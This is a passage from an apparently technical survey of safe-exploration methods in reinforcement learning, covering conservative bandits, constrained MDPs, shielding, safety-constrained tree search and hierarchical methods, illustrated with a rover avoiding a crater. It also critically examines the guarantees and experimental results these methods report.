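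A cruder approach would be to play the baseline until the savings cover the worst-case regret of an ordinary algorithm, and then run that algorithm. Wu and colleagues show that this can multiply the regret by a factor of the order of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example. The regret of Conservative UCB after $n$ steps with $K$ alternatives is of the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

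where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, so the price of caution is a separate sum that hardly grows with time. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid a cost of this size, apart from the logarithm.

In simulations with a baseline of 0.5, one better alternative at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB. It did only slightly worse when it also had to learn the baseline's average. A rival algorithm had lower regret but broke the condition in the early rounds, when this would matter most to a company short of cash. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that simple changes to the budget condition and the choice of action could improve performance significantly.

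### When the baseline can't restore the budget

On a slot machine, the baseline action always adds to the budget, but in an MDP, exploration may leave the agent in a state from which even the baseline earns very little. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires the total expected reward of the policies the agent has run so far to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's expected reward over the same period. The condition uses expected rather than actual reward because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck.

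The CUCRL2 algorithm starts each episode by computing the optimistic policy that UCRL2 would choose. It then computes the lowest reward that policy could get under any model consistent with the data, and adds this to similar low estimates for the earlier episodes. If the total meets the condition, the agent runs the new policy. Otherwise, it runs the baseline for that episode.

Garcelon and colleagues tested this on a warehouse that holds up to six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the condition at any $\alpha$ they tried. Unrestricted UCRL2 learned faster, but it broke the condition for a significant part of the first 15,000 steps, especially when $\alpha$ was small. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* argues that conservative algorithms perform poorly in practice because they spend so long building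 up a budget.

The proof for CUCRL2 also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which is stronger than the finite diameter that UCRL2 needs. This assumption excludes traps. It also excludes the rover's task, even if a crew hauls the rover out of the crater, because the detour policy never enters the crater. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether the assumption is avoidable. Their version for episodes of fixed length doesn't need it, since each episode starts afresh.

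With a recovery crew, the detour could serve as the rover's baseline. It earns 4 points a trip, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the rover must average at least 3.6. If a fall on the first step earns −1 and ends the trip, the rover can fall on eight of its first 100 trips, take the detour on the other 92, and still have exactly the 360 points it needs.

The limit loosens once the rover finds the 10-point route, because each trip along it adds 6.4 points to the budget and a first-step fall uses up only 4.6. The epsilon-greedy rover that falls on 22% of its trips averages 6.6 points, so it easily meets the condition in the long run.

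### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A constrained MDP prevents this by limiting cost separately from reward, so that extra reward can't make up for extra falls. The algorithm still has to assume something about the cost of an action it hasn't tried. OptCMDP, from *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, assumes the highest reward and the lowest cost that the data allow, so a rover using it would expect its first step south to be both rewarding and safe.

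Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, keep the optimism about reward but reverse it for cost. If the agent has tried an action $n$ times in a state, its margin of error is $\beta = \sqrt{Z/n}$, where $Z$ is a logarithmic factor. The algorithm OptPess-LP plans with the estimates

$$\bar{r} = \hat{r} + \alpha_r \beta \qquad \bar{c} = \hat{c} + (1 + HS)\,\beta$$

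where $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{c}$ are the average reward and cost so far, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $S$ is the number of states. The multiplier $\alpha_r$ is even larger than $1 + HS$, because the cautious cost limit may exclude the best policy for a while and the agent needs a strong reason to keep learning about it. Among all policies whose total $\bar{c}$ is within the limit $\tau$, the agent runs the one with the highest total $\bar{r}$.

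At first, there may be no policy that passes this test. The agent therefore needs a baseline policy that is strictly safe, meaning that its true expected cost $c^0$ is below the limit $\tau$. The agent runs the baseline until it has enough data for the pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost to fall below $(\tau + c^0)/2$. Slightly different policies then pass the test too, and the agent gradually explores policies further from the baseline.

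A second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for cases where the agent knows the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It estimates costs optimistically but subtracts a safety margin from the limit. The margin shrinks over time, and this caution makes up for early violations. In all three algorithms, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, $K$. They differ in the total amount by which the expected cost may exceed the limit over all episodes.

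| Algorithm | What the agent must know about safe policies | Total violation over $K$ episodes |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Only that one exists | Grows as $\sqrt{K}$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of a strictly safe one | Stays below a constant |
| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe one and its cost | Zero, with high probability |

The violation that OptCMDP permits doubles when the number of episodes quadruples. OptPess-PrimalDual has a constant bound on total violation, but safe episodes cancel unsafe ones in that total, so the bound doesn't limit the number of unsafe episodes.

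The constants are also enormous. On a map of 100 cells, with 16-step trips, four possible moves and a limit of 0.1 expected falls per trip, OptPess-LP at 95% confidence would repeat the detour about 13 trillion times before trying anything else. The proof for OptPess-PrimalDual puts no useful limit on violations during roughly the first 26 trillion trips, and that figure leaves out further constants and logarithms.

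At this limit, an agent can average ten falls per 100 trips with zero violation. The designer can't set the limit to zero, because no baseline could then have a cost strictly below it.

### A model of the part that matters for safety

The agent stays on the baseline for a long time because it has to learn everything about the task, including details that don't affect safety. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) assumes that the designers already know the part of the task that affects safety. For example, a robot arm may overheat if its motor runs too often. A model that predicts overheating needs to track recent motor use but not the position of the object the arm is reaching for.

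To build such a model, the designers keep every variable that affects the cost, directly or later through other variables, and drop the rest. For every action, two states that agree on the kept variables must have the same cost and the same probabilities for the next values of those variables. The agent can then calculate the exact expected cost of some policies before it acts.

AlwaysSafe works with two policies. The abstract policy $\pi_A$ looks only at the safety-relevant variables. It is safe from the first episode, but it may ignore information that matters for reward. The ground policy $\pi_G$ uses the full state and is optimistic about whatever the agent has yet to learn. The agent runs

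$$\pi = \begin{cases} \pi_G & \text{if } \max_{P' \in \Xi} V_C^{\pi_G}(P') \le \hat{c} \\ \pi_A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of models consistent with the data, $V_C^{\pi_G}(P')$ is the expected cost of $\pi_G$ under model $P'$, and $\hat{c}$ is the limit.

The ground policy often fails this test because the best policy usually uses the whole cost allowance, so even slight uncertainty puts its worst-case cost over the limit. Simão and colleagues added a version that plans with a lower cost limit, and keeps lowering it until the resulting policy passes the test at the original limit. In a task with six states, only this version reached the best permitted reward without violations, while the original rule never switched away from the abstract policy.

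In another test, an agent had to walk past a cliff on a 4×6 grid. OptCMDP exceeded the cost limit for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe never did, and it also lost less reward while learning, because the limit kept it away from poor routes. However, AlwaysSafe had a large advantage because every variable in this task affects the cost. Its safety model therefore fully described the moves and costs, and the agent only had to learn the rewards.

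The supplement by Simão and colleagues also shows that the limit applied to a cost for walking near the edge. A fall instead takes 100 points off the agent's reward and sends it back to the start. With a limit of 2, the best policy picks at random between a nine-step path with a cost of 4 and an 11-step path with no cost. Its cost is therefore twice the limit on half its trips, but its average cost meets the limit.

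### Falling back partway through

AlwaysSafe commits to one policy for a whole episode. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the agent switch to its baseline at any step. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, and goes ahead only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, $d$ is the limit, and $Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ is the estimated cost of taking action $a_t$ and then following the baseline. The estimate includes a penalty at every step for uncertainty in the agent's model. If the sum reaches the limit, the baseline acts instead.

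Suppose a fall counts as 1 toward a limit of 0.1, and there is no discounting. The rover starts along the edge. Its pessimistic estimate of the chance of a fall is 0.04 if it takes one step before the detour policy takes over, and 0.07 if it takes two. With a third step, the estimate would be 0.12, which is over the limit, so the detour policy takes control after the second step and drives the rover away from the edge. The estimate of 0.07 already included the risk of this retreat. If the rover falls anyway, $c_{<t}$ becomes 1 and the baseline takes over for the rest of the episode, but it can't undo the fall.

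SOOPER improves its policy in a learned model, where crashes do no damage. A simulated episode ends wherever the baseline policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from that point. The agent so learns to avoid handovers when it can safely earn more by itself. A bonus for uncertain actions leads it to collect data that make the cost estimates more precise, so later safety checks allow more actions. OptPess-LP and SOOPER both add a bonus to the reward while they learn about costs, whereas SafeMDP maps its safe set without considering reward.

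Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes Gaussian disturbances, smooth dynamics with known constants, a model whose margins of error contain the true dynamics, and a reset after each episode. The most important assumption is a baseline that is safe under every model the agent considers plausible at the start.

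Wendl and colleagues trained a baseline under slightly wrong dynamics in five simulated tasks, then let SOOPER continue training under the true dynamics. In every task, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training and did at least as well as any other tested algorithm that also stayed within the limit. The comparison included the algorithm from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), which also relies on a backup policy. In another test, SOOPER started from a baseline trained on two million recorded transitions and again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

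Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five runs, it ended with about twice the baseline's reward and met the constraint throughout. This is much better evidence than a grid-world result, because delays and noise in the hardware could have made the cost estimates unreliable. However, the practical version replaces the model in the proof with a group of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. In the simulations, each cost figure was normally an average over 128 trajectories, so an average within the limit could include some trajectories that exceeded it.

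### Three different promises

These methods give weaker guarantees than SafeMDP and its successors, which keep the agent within a set of states certified as safe. The table shows what each guarantee means for 100 trips by the rover, with a crew available to haul it out and the detour as its baseline.

| Promise | Falls it permits in 100 trips | Harm it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward at least 90% of the baseline's | Eight first-step falls, or more if the rover finds a better route | Any harm that costs little reward |
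| At most 0.1 expected falls per trip | Ten on average | Rare disasters that fit within the average |
| Every visited state safe, with 95% probability | None, with 95% probability | Dangers that the safety measure misses |

A cost limit can also be a limit on probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* uses a constrained MDP to limit the chance of an unsafe trajectory. If a fall costs 1 and ends the trip, the rover's expected cost is its chance of falling. But the limit applies to each trip separately, so a limit of 1% per trip still allows a 63% chance of at least one fall in 100 trips.

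*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same objection to limits on averages as Oh and colleagues. But guaranteeing safety in every state is harder. The 2026 paper notes that methods offering safety during training typically assume known or stable dynamics and a safe initial controller. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and guarantees for particular states as open problems for their own approach.

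Certifying states as safe doesn't prevent harm that builds up with repeated visits, as on Moldovan and Abbeel's weak bridge, where a cost limit could cap the number of crossings. A rover that spends its first hundred trips mapping safe ground may never enter an unsafe cell, but if it brings back no samples, it violates the guarantee about reward from the start.

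## Safety checks inside trees and hierarchies, from 2018

Search trees and task hierarchies were invented mainly for speed. From 2018, researchers added explicit safety limits to agents that use either one. Some of these methods block dangerous actions before the agent takes them, while others only train the agent to take fewer of them.

### Shielding

In 2018, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed shielding, which places a checking program between a learning agent and its environment. The designers supply a safety rule in formal logic, such as "the rover is never in the crater", and an abstract model of the environment. The model lists the states that can follow each action, but it doesn't need their probabilities, and it leaves out rewards and anything else that doesn't affect the rule. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin,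 2020) describes shielding as analysing every state in advance to find the unsafe actions.

The calculation starts with $W_0$, the set of states that satisfy the rule, and repeatedly removes states from which the agent can't be sure of staying in the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

$\text{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that may follow action $a$ in state $s$. $W$ is the set that remains when no more states are removed, and the shield permits an action only if every state it may lead to is in $W$.

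Suppose the rover beside the crater now has momentum. On each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and it then moves that many cells towards the crater. If the crater is three cells ahead and the speed is 3, the rover hasn't broken the rule yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so, because even with full braking it moves two cells and then one. The calculation therefore removes this state. It also removes the state one cell from the crater at speed 3, so a rover four cells away at speed 2 may not speed up, as that would take it there.

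A shield can offer the agent only the permitted actions, or it can let the agent choose and replace any choice that it blocks. The main result guarantees that the rover never breaks the rule, even while it explores at random, and always has a permitted action, provided that it starts in $W$ and the model includes every outcome that can really occur. If the model leaves out an icy patch where the brakes fail, the guarantee no longer holds.

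A shield can also use probabilities to block only the actions that are too risky, as Brorholt and colleagues' shield did near the gravity well.

### Looking a few moves ahead

Checking every state is impossible in many tasks. Even a small Pac-Man grid has about $10^{16}$ reachable states, according to Busatto-Gaston and colleagues. An agent can instead search a few moves ahead from its current state.

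Kartal and colleagues tried this in Pommerman, the game in which exploring agents are killed by their own bombs. They calculated that an agent that moves at random after placing a bomb has about a 40% chance of dying in the explosion. At that rate, it survives five bombs only about 8% of the time. In a long corridor, only one of the $5^9$ (about two million) possible sequences of nine moves is safe.

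Their method trains a single neural network with 24 workers that play in parallel. In the basic version, one worker chooses its moves with UCT, the tree search based on confidence bounds, and the network learns to imitate that worker. The imitation enters the worker's training loss as an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

The first term is the loss of A3C, a standard learning algorithm, and the second grows when the network's choices differ from the search's. The other 23 workers follow the network with no check on their moves, so the search protects them only through what the network has learned from it.

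On an 8×8 board with two players, this agent learned faster than plain A3C and ended with a better policy against a skilled opponent. A search with 75 simulated games per move helped more than one with 150, probably because the faster search gave the network more examples. Kartal and colleagues write that fewer training episodes ended in suicide with imitation, but their graphs show only reward, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

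Busatto-Gaston and colleagues put the safety rule inside the search. Their agent plays Pac-Man by searching ten moves ahead under the rule that it must not touch a ghost. They call this rule symbolic advice, and the search uses it in two ways. Selection advice restricts the branches that the search may follow. An action $a_0$ is permitted only if

$$\forall s_1\, \exists a_1\, \forall s_2\, \dots \; \text{the resulting path satisfies the rule}$$

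An action passes if, however the ghosts move, Pac-Man can always respond with a move that keeps it safe. A logic solver checks this condition during play. To save time, it checks only three steps ahead. If no action passes, the agent may take any action.

Simulation advice limits the random playouts that estimate the value of a new position to those in which Pac-Man avoids the ghosts, including those in which it escapes because a ghost happens to turn away. The table shows results from 100 games in each setting on the small grid. The remaining games were draws.

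| Method | Four random ghosts | One chasing ghost, three random |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 17 won, 59 lost | 11 won, 85 lost |
| Selection advice only | 25 won, 54 lost | 16 won, 82 lost |
| Simulation advice only | 71 won, 29 lost | 27 won, 70 lost |
| Both | 85 won, 15 lost | 33 won, 66 lost |
| Human players | 44 won, 56 lost | 24 won, 76 lost |

The strict check alone helped little, perhaps because three steps of warning often come too late. Most of the gain came from better playouts. A random playout in which Pac-Man runs into a ghost is weak evidence of whether the position was good. Search with both kinds of advice took about three times as long per move as plain search, but plain search given the same time still won only 26% of games against random ghosts.

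Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that the search still converges to the best move if the selection advice never excludes the best policy. A large enough penalty for losing ensures this, because unsafe moves are then never optimal. The proof builds on Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis of UCT, so the gap that Shah and colleagues found in that analysis may affect this proof too.

### Refusing to expand a branch

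C-MCTS, from Parthasarathy and colleagues, learns to predict cost instead of relying on designers to write down what counts as unsafe, as they can in Pac-Man. It works in a constrained MDP, where total cost must stay below a limit. The training data comes beforehand from a detailed simulator that is too slow for planning during use, and the search runs on a rougher one. The agent can break its constraints in the detailed simulator without doing any damage. Parthasarathy and colleagues make it do so by varying the penalty for cost, which produces examples on both sides of the limit.

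During the search, C-MCTS refuses to expand an action if

$$C_{\text{path}} + \gamma^t\, \hat{Q}_C(s_t, a_t) > \hat{c}$$

where $C_{\text{path}}$ is the discounted cost on the way to the current node, $\hat{Q}_C$ is the predicted cost from there on, and $\hat{c}$ is the limit. If the limit is 1, the path has cost 0.4 and the discounted prediction is 0.7, the search leaves the branch out.

The prediction is an average over several neural networks. If they disagree too much, the method ignores the prediction and expands the branch anyway. Methods such as SafeMDP do the opposite, keeping an agent away from anything it can't show to be safe from its data. When Parthasarathy and colleagues set the permitted disagreement to 0.1, the method ignored most predictions and the agent exceeded its cost limit, but at 0.5 the agent stayed within the limit.

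The main test was Rocksample, in which a rover collects good rocks and leaves bad ones. Each use of its sensor adds a cost of 1, and the total discounted cost may not exceed 1, so the constraint limits sensor use rather than preventing accidents. On a 7×7 grid with eight rocks, CC-MCP, an earlier search method that adjusts the penalty for cost while it plans, needed about a million rounds per decision to earn 9.83 points. C-MCTS earned 11.0 with 1,024 rounds. It also had fewer violations than CC-MCP, although its average cost was closer to the limit.

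A second test is closer to the rover's problem. An agent crosses an 8×8 grid, and in the top row the wind pushes it down one square 30% of the time, which can take it into an unsafe area. The planning simulator had no wind, while in the detailed simulator the wind pushed the agent down 25% of the time. CC-MCP used only the windless simulator and sometimes took the route along the top. C-MCTS avoided that route and had no violations in 100 episodes, even though its training data understated the wind.

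Cutting a branch doesn't remove its earlier influence on the tree. Suppose ten simulated trips pass through a node, four by an unsafe shortcut worth 1 and six by a safe route worth 0.5. The node's average is 0.7. If the search then bans the shortcut but keeps the average, it will prefer this node to another whose safe route is worth 0.6. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, correct the values and visit counts after each cut. They also object that several earlier constrained searches are guaranteed to meet their limits only after infinitely many rounds, while a robot has to act after finitely many. In their method, the tree contains only actions that are safe according to the search so far, so the robot can stop planning at any time.

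### Average cost and the worst cases

A limit on average cost allows bad episodes if good ones offset them. Suppose one policy scrapes the rover's wheels on every trip, at a cost of 1. Another is harmless on 95 trips in 100 but does serious damage on the other five, at a cost of 20 each. Both average a cost of 1 per trip, so both satisfy a limit of 2.

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, limit the average over the worst cases instead. This measure is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

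$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \int_{\alpha}^{1} \text{VaR}_u(Z)\, du$$

$\text{VaR}_u(Z)$ is the cost that a trip stays at or below with probability $u$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of trips. It is 1 for the policy that scrapes the wheels. It is 10 for the other policy, because five of that policy's ten worst trips out of 100 cost 20 and the other five cost nothing. The second policy now exceeds a limit of 2. A larger $\alpha$ averages over a smaller share of the costliest trips, although the paper's introduction mistakenly says the opposite.

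CVaR adds less when every accident is equally bad. If a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, $\text{CVaR}_{0.9}$ is ten times the chance of a fall, as long as that chance is at most 10%. A CVaR limit of 0.5 then permits falls on up to 5% of trips, as does a limit of 0.05 on average cost.

The search algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, adds a penalty to UCT's usual index:

$$U = Q + \beta_R \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{1+n}} - \lambda\left(\widehat{\text{CVaR}} + \beta_C \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{1+n}} - B\right)$$

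Here $N$ and $n$ count visits to the node and to the action, $B$ is the remaining risk budget, and $\lambda$ rises when the estimated risk goes over that budget. The two square roots are the same, so once $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta_R/\beta_C$, uncertainty lowers an action's score instead of raising it.

Estimating rare outcomes takes a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true value exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ with high probability, provided that each node has been visited enough times. Their formula requires about 148,000 visits to every node for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence and $\alpha = 0.9$, and a hundred times as many at $\alpha = 0.99$. A second algorithm, W-MCTS, allows for errors in the model by adding a safety margin to the cost estimate. The margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

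The tests included four simulated driving tasks. The table gives the averages over 30 runs for the highway.

| Algorithm | Reward | CVaR at 0.9 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.414 | 0.695 | 0.573 |
| Constrained search | 0.535 | 0.563 | 0.448 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.298 | 0.221 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.236 | 0.148 |

It is unclear from these results whether the algorithms met the limit, which was 0.2 for each of 20 planned steps, or 4 in total. If the CVaR figures are per step, even W-MCTS went slightly over the limit, and if they are totals, plain search met it easily. The tests also don't show how the algorithms behave when safety and reward conflict, because the average reward and average cost add up to nearly 1 for every algorithm on every road, which means the safest drivers earned the most.

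### Options that avoid surprises

Safety in a hierarchy is harder to define, because an agent that learns its own options (multi-step behaviors with rules for where they start and stop) has no designer to list the dangerous ones. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, used unpredictability as a sign of danger. After each step, the agent compares the reward and the value of the next state with what it had predicted. The difference, $\delta$, is called the temporal-difference error. The agent then maximizes

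$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_0,\omega_0) - \psi\, \delta^2\right]$$

where $Q(s_0,\omega_0)$ is the value of starting with option $\omega_0$ in state $s_0$, and $\psi$ sets the penalty for surprises. The penalty applies only to the first state and option of an episode.

The first test was a four-room grid with a patch of slippery squares. Each slippery square gave a random reward between −15 and 15, so its average reward was the same as an ordinary square's. Agents without the penalty crossed the patch about as often as they went around it. Agents with $\psi = 0.05$ mostly went around it, and their returns varied less from episode to episode.

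Jain and colleagues also trained agents on three Atari games. The table gives average scores over 100 games, with standard deviations in brackets.

| $\psi$ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

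A moderate penalty improved the best score in every game, but the most consistent agent in Q\*bert was also by far the worst. An agent can be consistently bad, so low variability is a poor definition of safety. If the rover loses exactly 100 points every time it falls into the crater, it soon predicts the loss perfectly and $\delta$ is zero, so only the ordinary reward discourages the fall. But the rover would incur a penalty in a harmless patch where samples are sometimes valuable and sometimes worthless. The penalty also can't prevent the first accident, because the agent has to visit a state before it can learn that the results there vary.

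### Counting every unsafe step

OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for measuring how well agents respect constraints during training, on November 21, 2019. In one task, a small robot with a distance sensor drives to a goal among hazard zones, and each step inside a zone counts as one constraint violation. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state such problems, so that researchers could compare algorithms on the same terms.

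Ray and colleagues measure harm during learning by the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training. Suppose a robot spends 10% of its first 200,000 steps in hazard zones and none of the next 800,000. Its final policy has a cost of zero, but the robot took 20,000 unsafe steps during training, a cost rate of 2%. If training continues to ten million steps without another violation, the cost rate falls to 0.2%, although the number of unsafe steps hasn't changed. Cost rates are therefore comparable only between runs of equal length.

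In Ray and colleagues' own tests, the version of PPO with an adjustable penalty also looked much safer at the end of training than over training as a whole. OpenAI's announcement describes the ideal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. An agent that learns about hazard zones only by entering them can't reach that ideal.

### Safe subgoals

When the goal is distant, an agent can satisfy its safety constraints by doing nothing. Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues argue in *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024) that such constraints discourage an agent from exploring far enough to find the goal. During training, their method supplies a safety-constrained driving policy with subgoals on the way to the final goal. The trained policy works without them. In simulated navigation tasks, it collided in 3% of cases on average and succeeded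 in more than 80%.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) applies safety checks at both levels of a hierarchy. In its method, ITES, an upper policy sets a subgoal several steps ahead and a lower policy moves the robot towards it. A cost model estimates the probability that a subgoal is safe, and the upper policy learns to choose subgoals with a high estimate. A safe subgoal may still lie behind an obstacle, so the upper policy also learns to keep the predicted cost of the rest of the episode within the limit.

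The lower policy could still hit something on the way to a safe subgoal. To discourage this, ITES simulates its next moves in a learned world model, stops after a random number of steps, and uses the cost model to score the state it has reached. Checking every simulated step made training less stable. The score becomes part of the training loss:

$$L = -Q(s,a,s_g) - \beta\, C_M(s_n, s)$$

where $Q$ is the expected progress towards subgoal $s_g$, $C_M$ is the estimated probability that the simulated state $s_n$ is safe, and $\beta$ is a chosen weight. The robot then acts without a further check. In the published algorithm, the world model influences what the lower policy learns but doesn't veto a dangerous move.

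The main tests used a robot arm that pushes an object and a four-legged robot in two mazes, where each step too close to a wall adds a safety penalty of 1. The table compares ITES with SafeDreamer, a strong method that also learns a world model but has no hierarchy.

| Task and cost limit | ITES: success, cost | SafeDreamer: success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze, 25 | 88%, 15.2 | 0%, 13.0 |
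| W-shaped maze, 200 | 35%, 183 | 0%, 216.3 |
| Pushing an object, 25 | 42%, 12.8 | 0%, 6.7 |

In the C-shaped maze, SafeDreamer and two other methods had low costs mainly because the robot stayed still. ITES is clearly better at finishing the tasks, but it is less safe than its average costs make it look. In the W-shaped maze, the robot is allowed to spend 40% of a 500-step episode too close to a wall. Gorbov and colleagues write that ITES consistently met the limit across its five runs, but they report a cost of 15.2 ± 17.3 in the C-shaped maze. If 17.3 is the standard deviation across runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because costs can't be negative.

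These results were also measured after training. ITES begins with 30,000 random steps, equal to 60 full episodes in the maze, to collect data for the cost model and the world model. Nothing protects the robot during this phase. Afterwards, the cost model detects only 20% to 30% of hazardous states and needs about 500,000 training steps to become reliable, so the robot still has little protection early in learning.

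### Where the accidents happen

The effect of these methods on a real robot's first trips depends on how they learn what is dangerous and whether they check the robot's moves.

| Method | Source of knowledge about danger | Check on real moves |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | The designers' rule and model | Blocks every move that could lead out of the safe set |
| Symbolic advice | The designers' rule and the game's own rules | Searches three steps ahead, with no block if nothing passes |
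| Shallow search in Pommerman | Simulated games and the agents' own deaths | None for most workers |
| C-MCTS | Violations in a detailed simulator | Leaves out branches with a high predicted cost |
| CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS | Simulated trips | Penalize moves with costly worst cases |
| Safe Option-Critic | Surprises during the agent's own trials | None |
| ITES | Random steps, then further violations | None |

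Only shielding can guarantee that a real rover never falls while it learns, but the designers must first supply an accurate model. C-MCTS can also protect the rover on its first real trip, but only as well as the detailed simulator represents the crater. ITES needs neither a model nor a simulator at the start, so if it trains on the real robot, the accidents happen to that robot. A rover that starts in the row beside the crater and moves at random has a one in four chance of falling on the first of those 30,000 steps.

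## What cannot be learned safely without help, from 2019

Shielding can protect a rover on its first trip because the designers supply a model of the crater, and safe sets can because the designers supply a safe place to start. A rover without such knowledge has no safe way to explore, whatever rule it follows. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two small worlds that differ only in which of two actions is fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

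### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in front of two identical doors. Behind one, it earns 1 point per step forever. The other destroys it, so it earns nothing from then on. Waiting outside is safe but also earns nothing. In world A the good door is on the left, and in world B it is on the right.

The agent sees exactly the same things in both worlds until it goes through a door, so it has to behave the same way in both. Let $p$ be the probability that it ever chooses the left door and $q$ the probability that it ever chooses the right one. Over $T$ steps, its regret is at least $(1-p)T$ in world A and $(1-q)T$ in world B. Together these come to

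$$(2 - p - q)\,T \ge T$$

because $p + q$ can't exceed 1. In at least one of the worlds, the agent therefore loses half or more of the reward it could have had, and a longer run doesn't reduce that share. The table shows three ways of choosing at the first step, over 1,000 steps.

| Choice | Average reward in world A | Average reward in world B | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1,000 | 0 | 0 in A, 100% in B |
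| Coin toss | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Neither door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing both doors is the only choice that is safe in both worlds, but it gives up all the reward. Confidence bounds don't help because the agent has no data on either door, so an optimistic agent goes through one of them while a cautious agent waits forever. UCRL2 avoids this problem only because it assumes a finite diameter, which rules out a door with no way back.

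In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) examine refusal more closely. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that committing gives a positive reward in one familiar situation, and that the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between situations.

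Suppose $L$ is 1, and for 1,000 rounds every situation is 1,000 units from the familiar one. Committing earns either 1 every time or $1 - 1{,}000 = -999$ every time. An agent that never commits misses 1,000 points in the first case, and an agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the average regret is at least about 500 whatever the agent does.

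Caution works if the situations all come from one fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where the results so far don't show that committing does harm. The region is larger when the planned run is longer. Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per round falls towards zero, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a situation. Unlike the agent at the two doors, this agent has a familiar situation to start from.

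### An agent that has to try everything

Regret is a demanding standard because one early mistake counts against the agent forever. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that a much less demanding standard is also dangerous.

They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. These environments need not be MDPs. They may hide things from the agent, change their rules over time, and never reset. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled so that the maximum reward forever is worth 1. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$,

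$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \right] = 0$$

with probability 1. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value still achievable from there. The agent only has to do as well as possible from wherever it ends up, so an agent stuck in a trap passes, just as under the PAC-MDP standard. A weaker version requires only the average gap to vanish.

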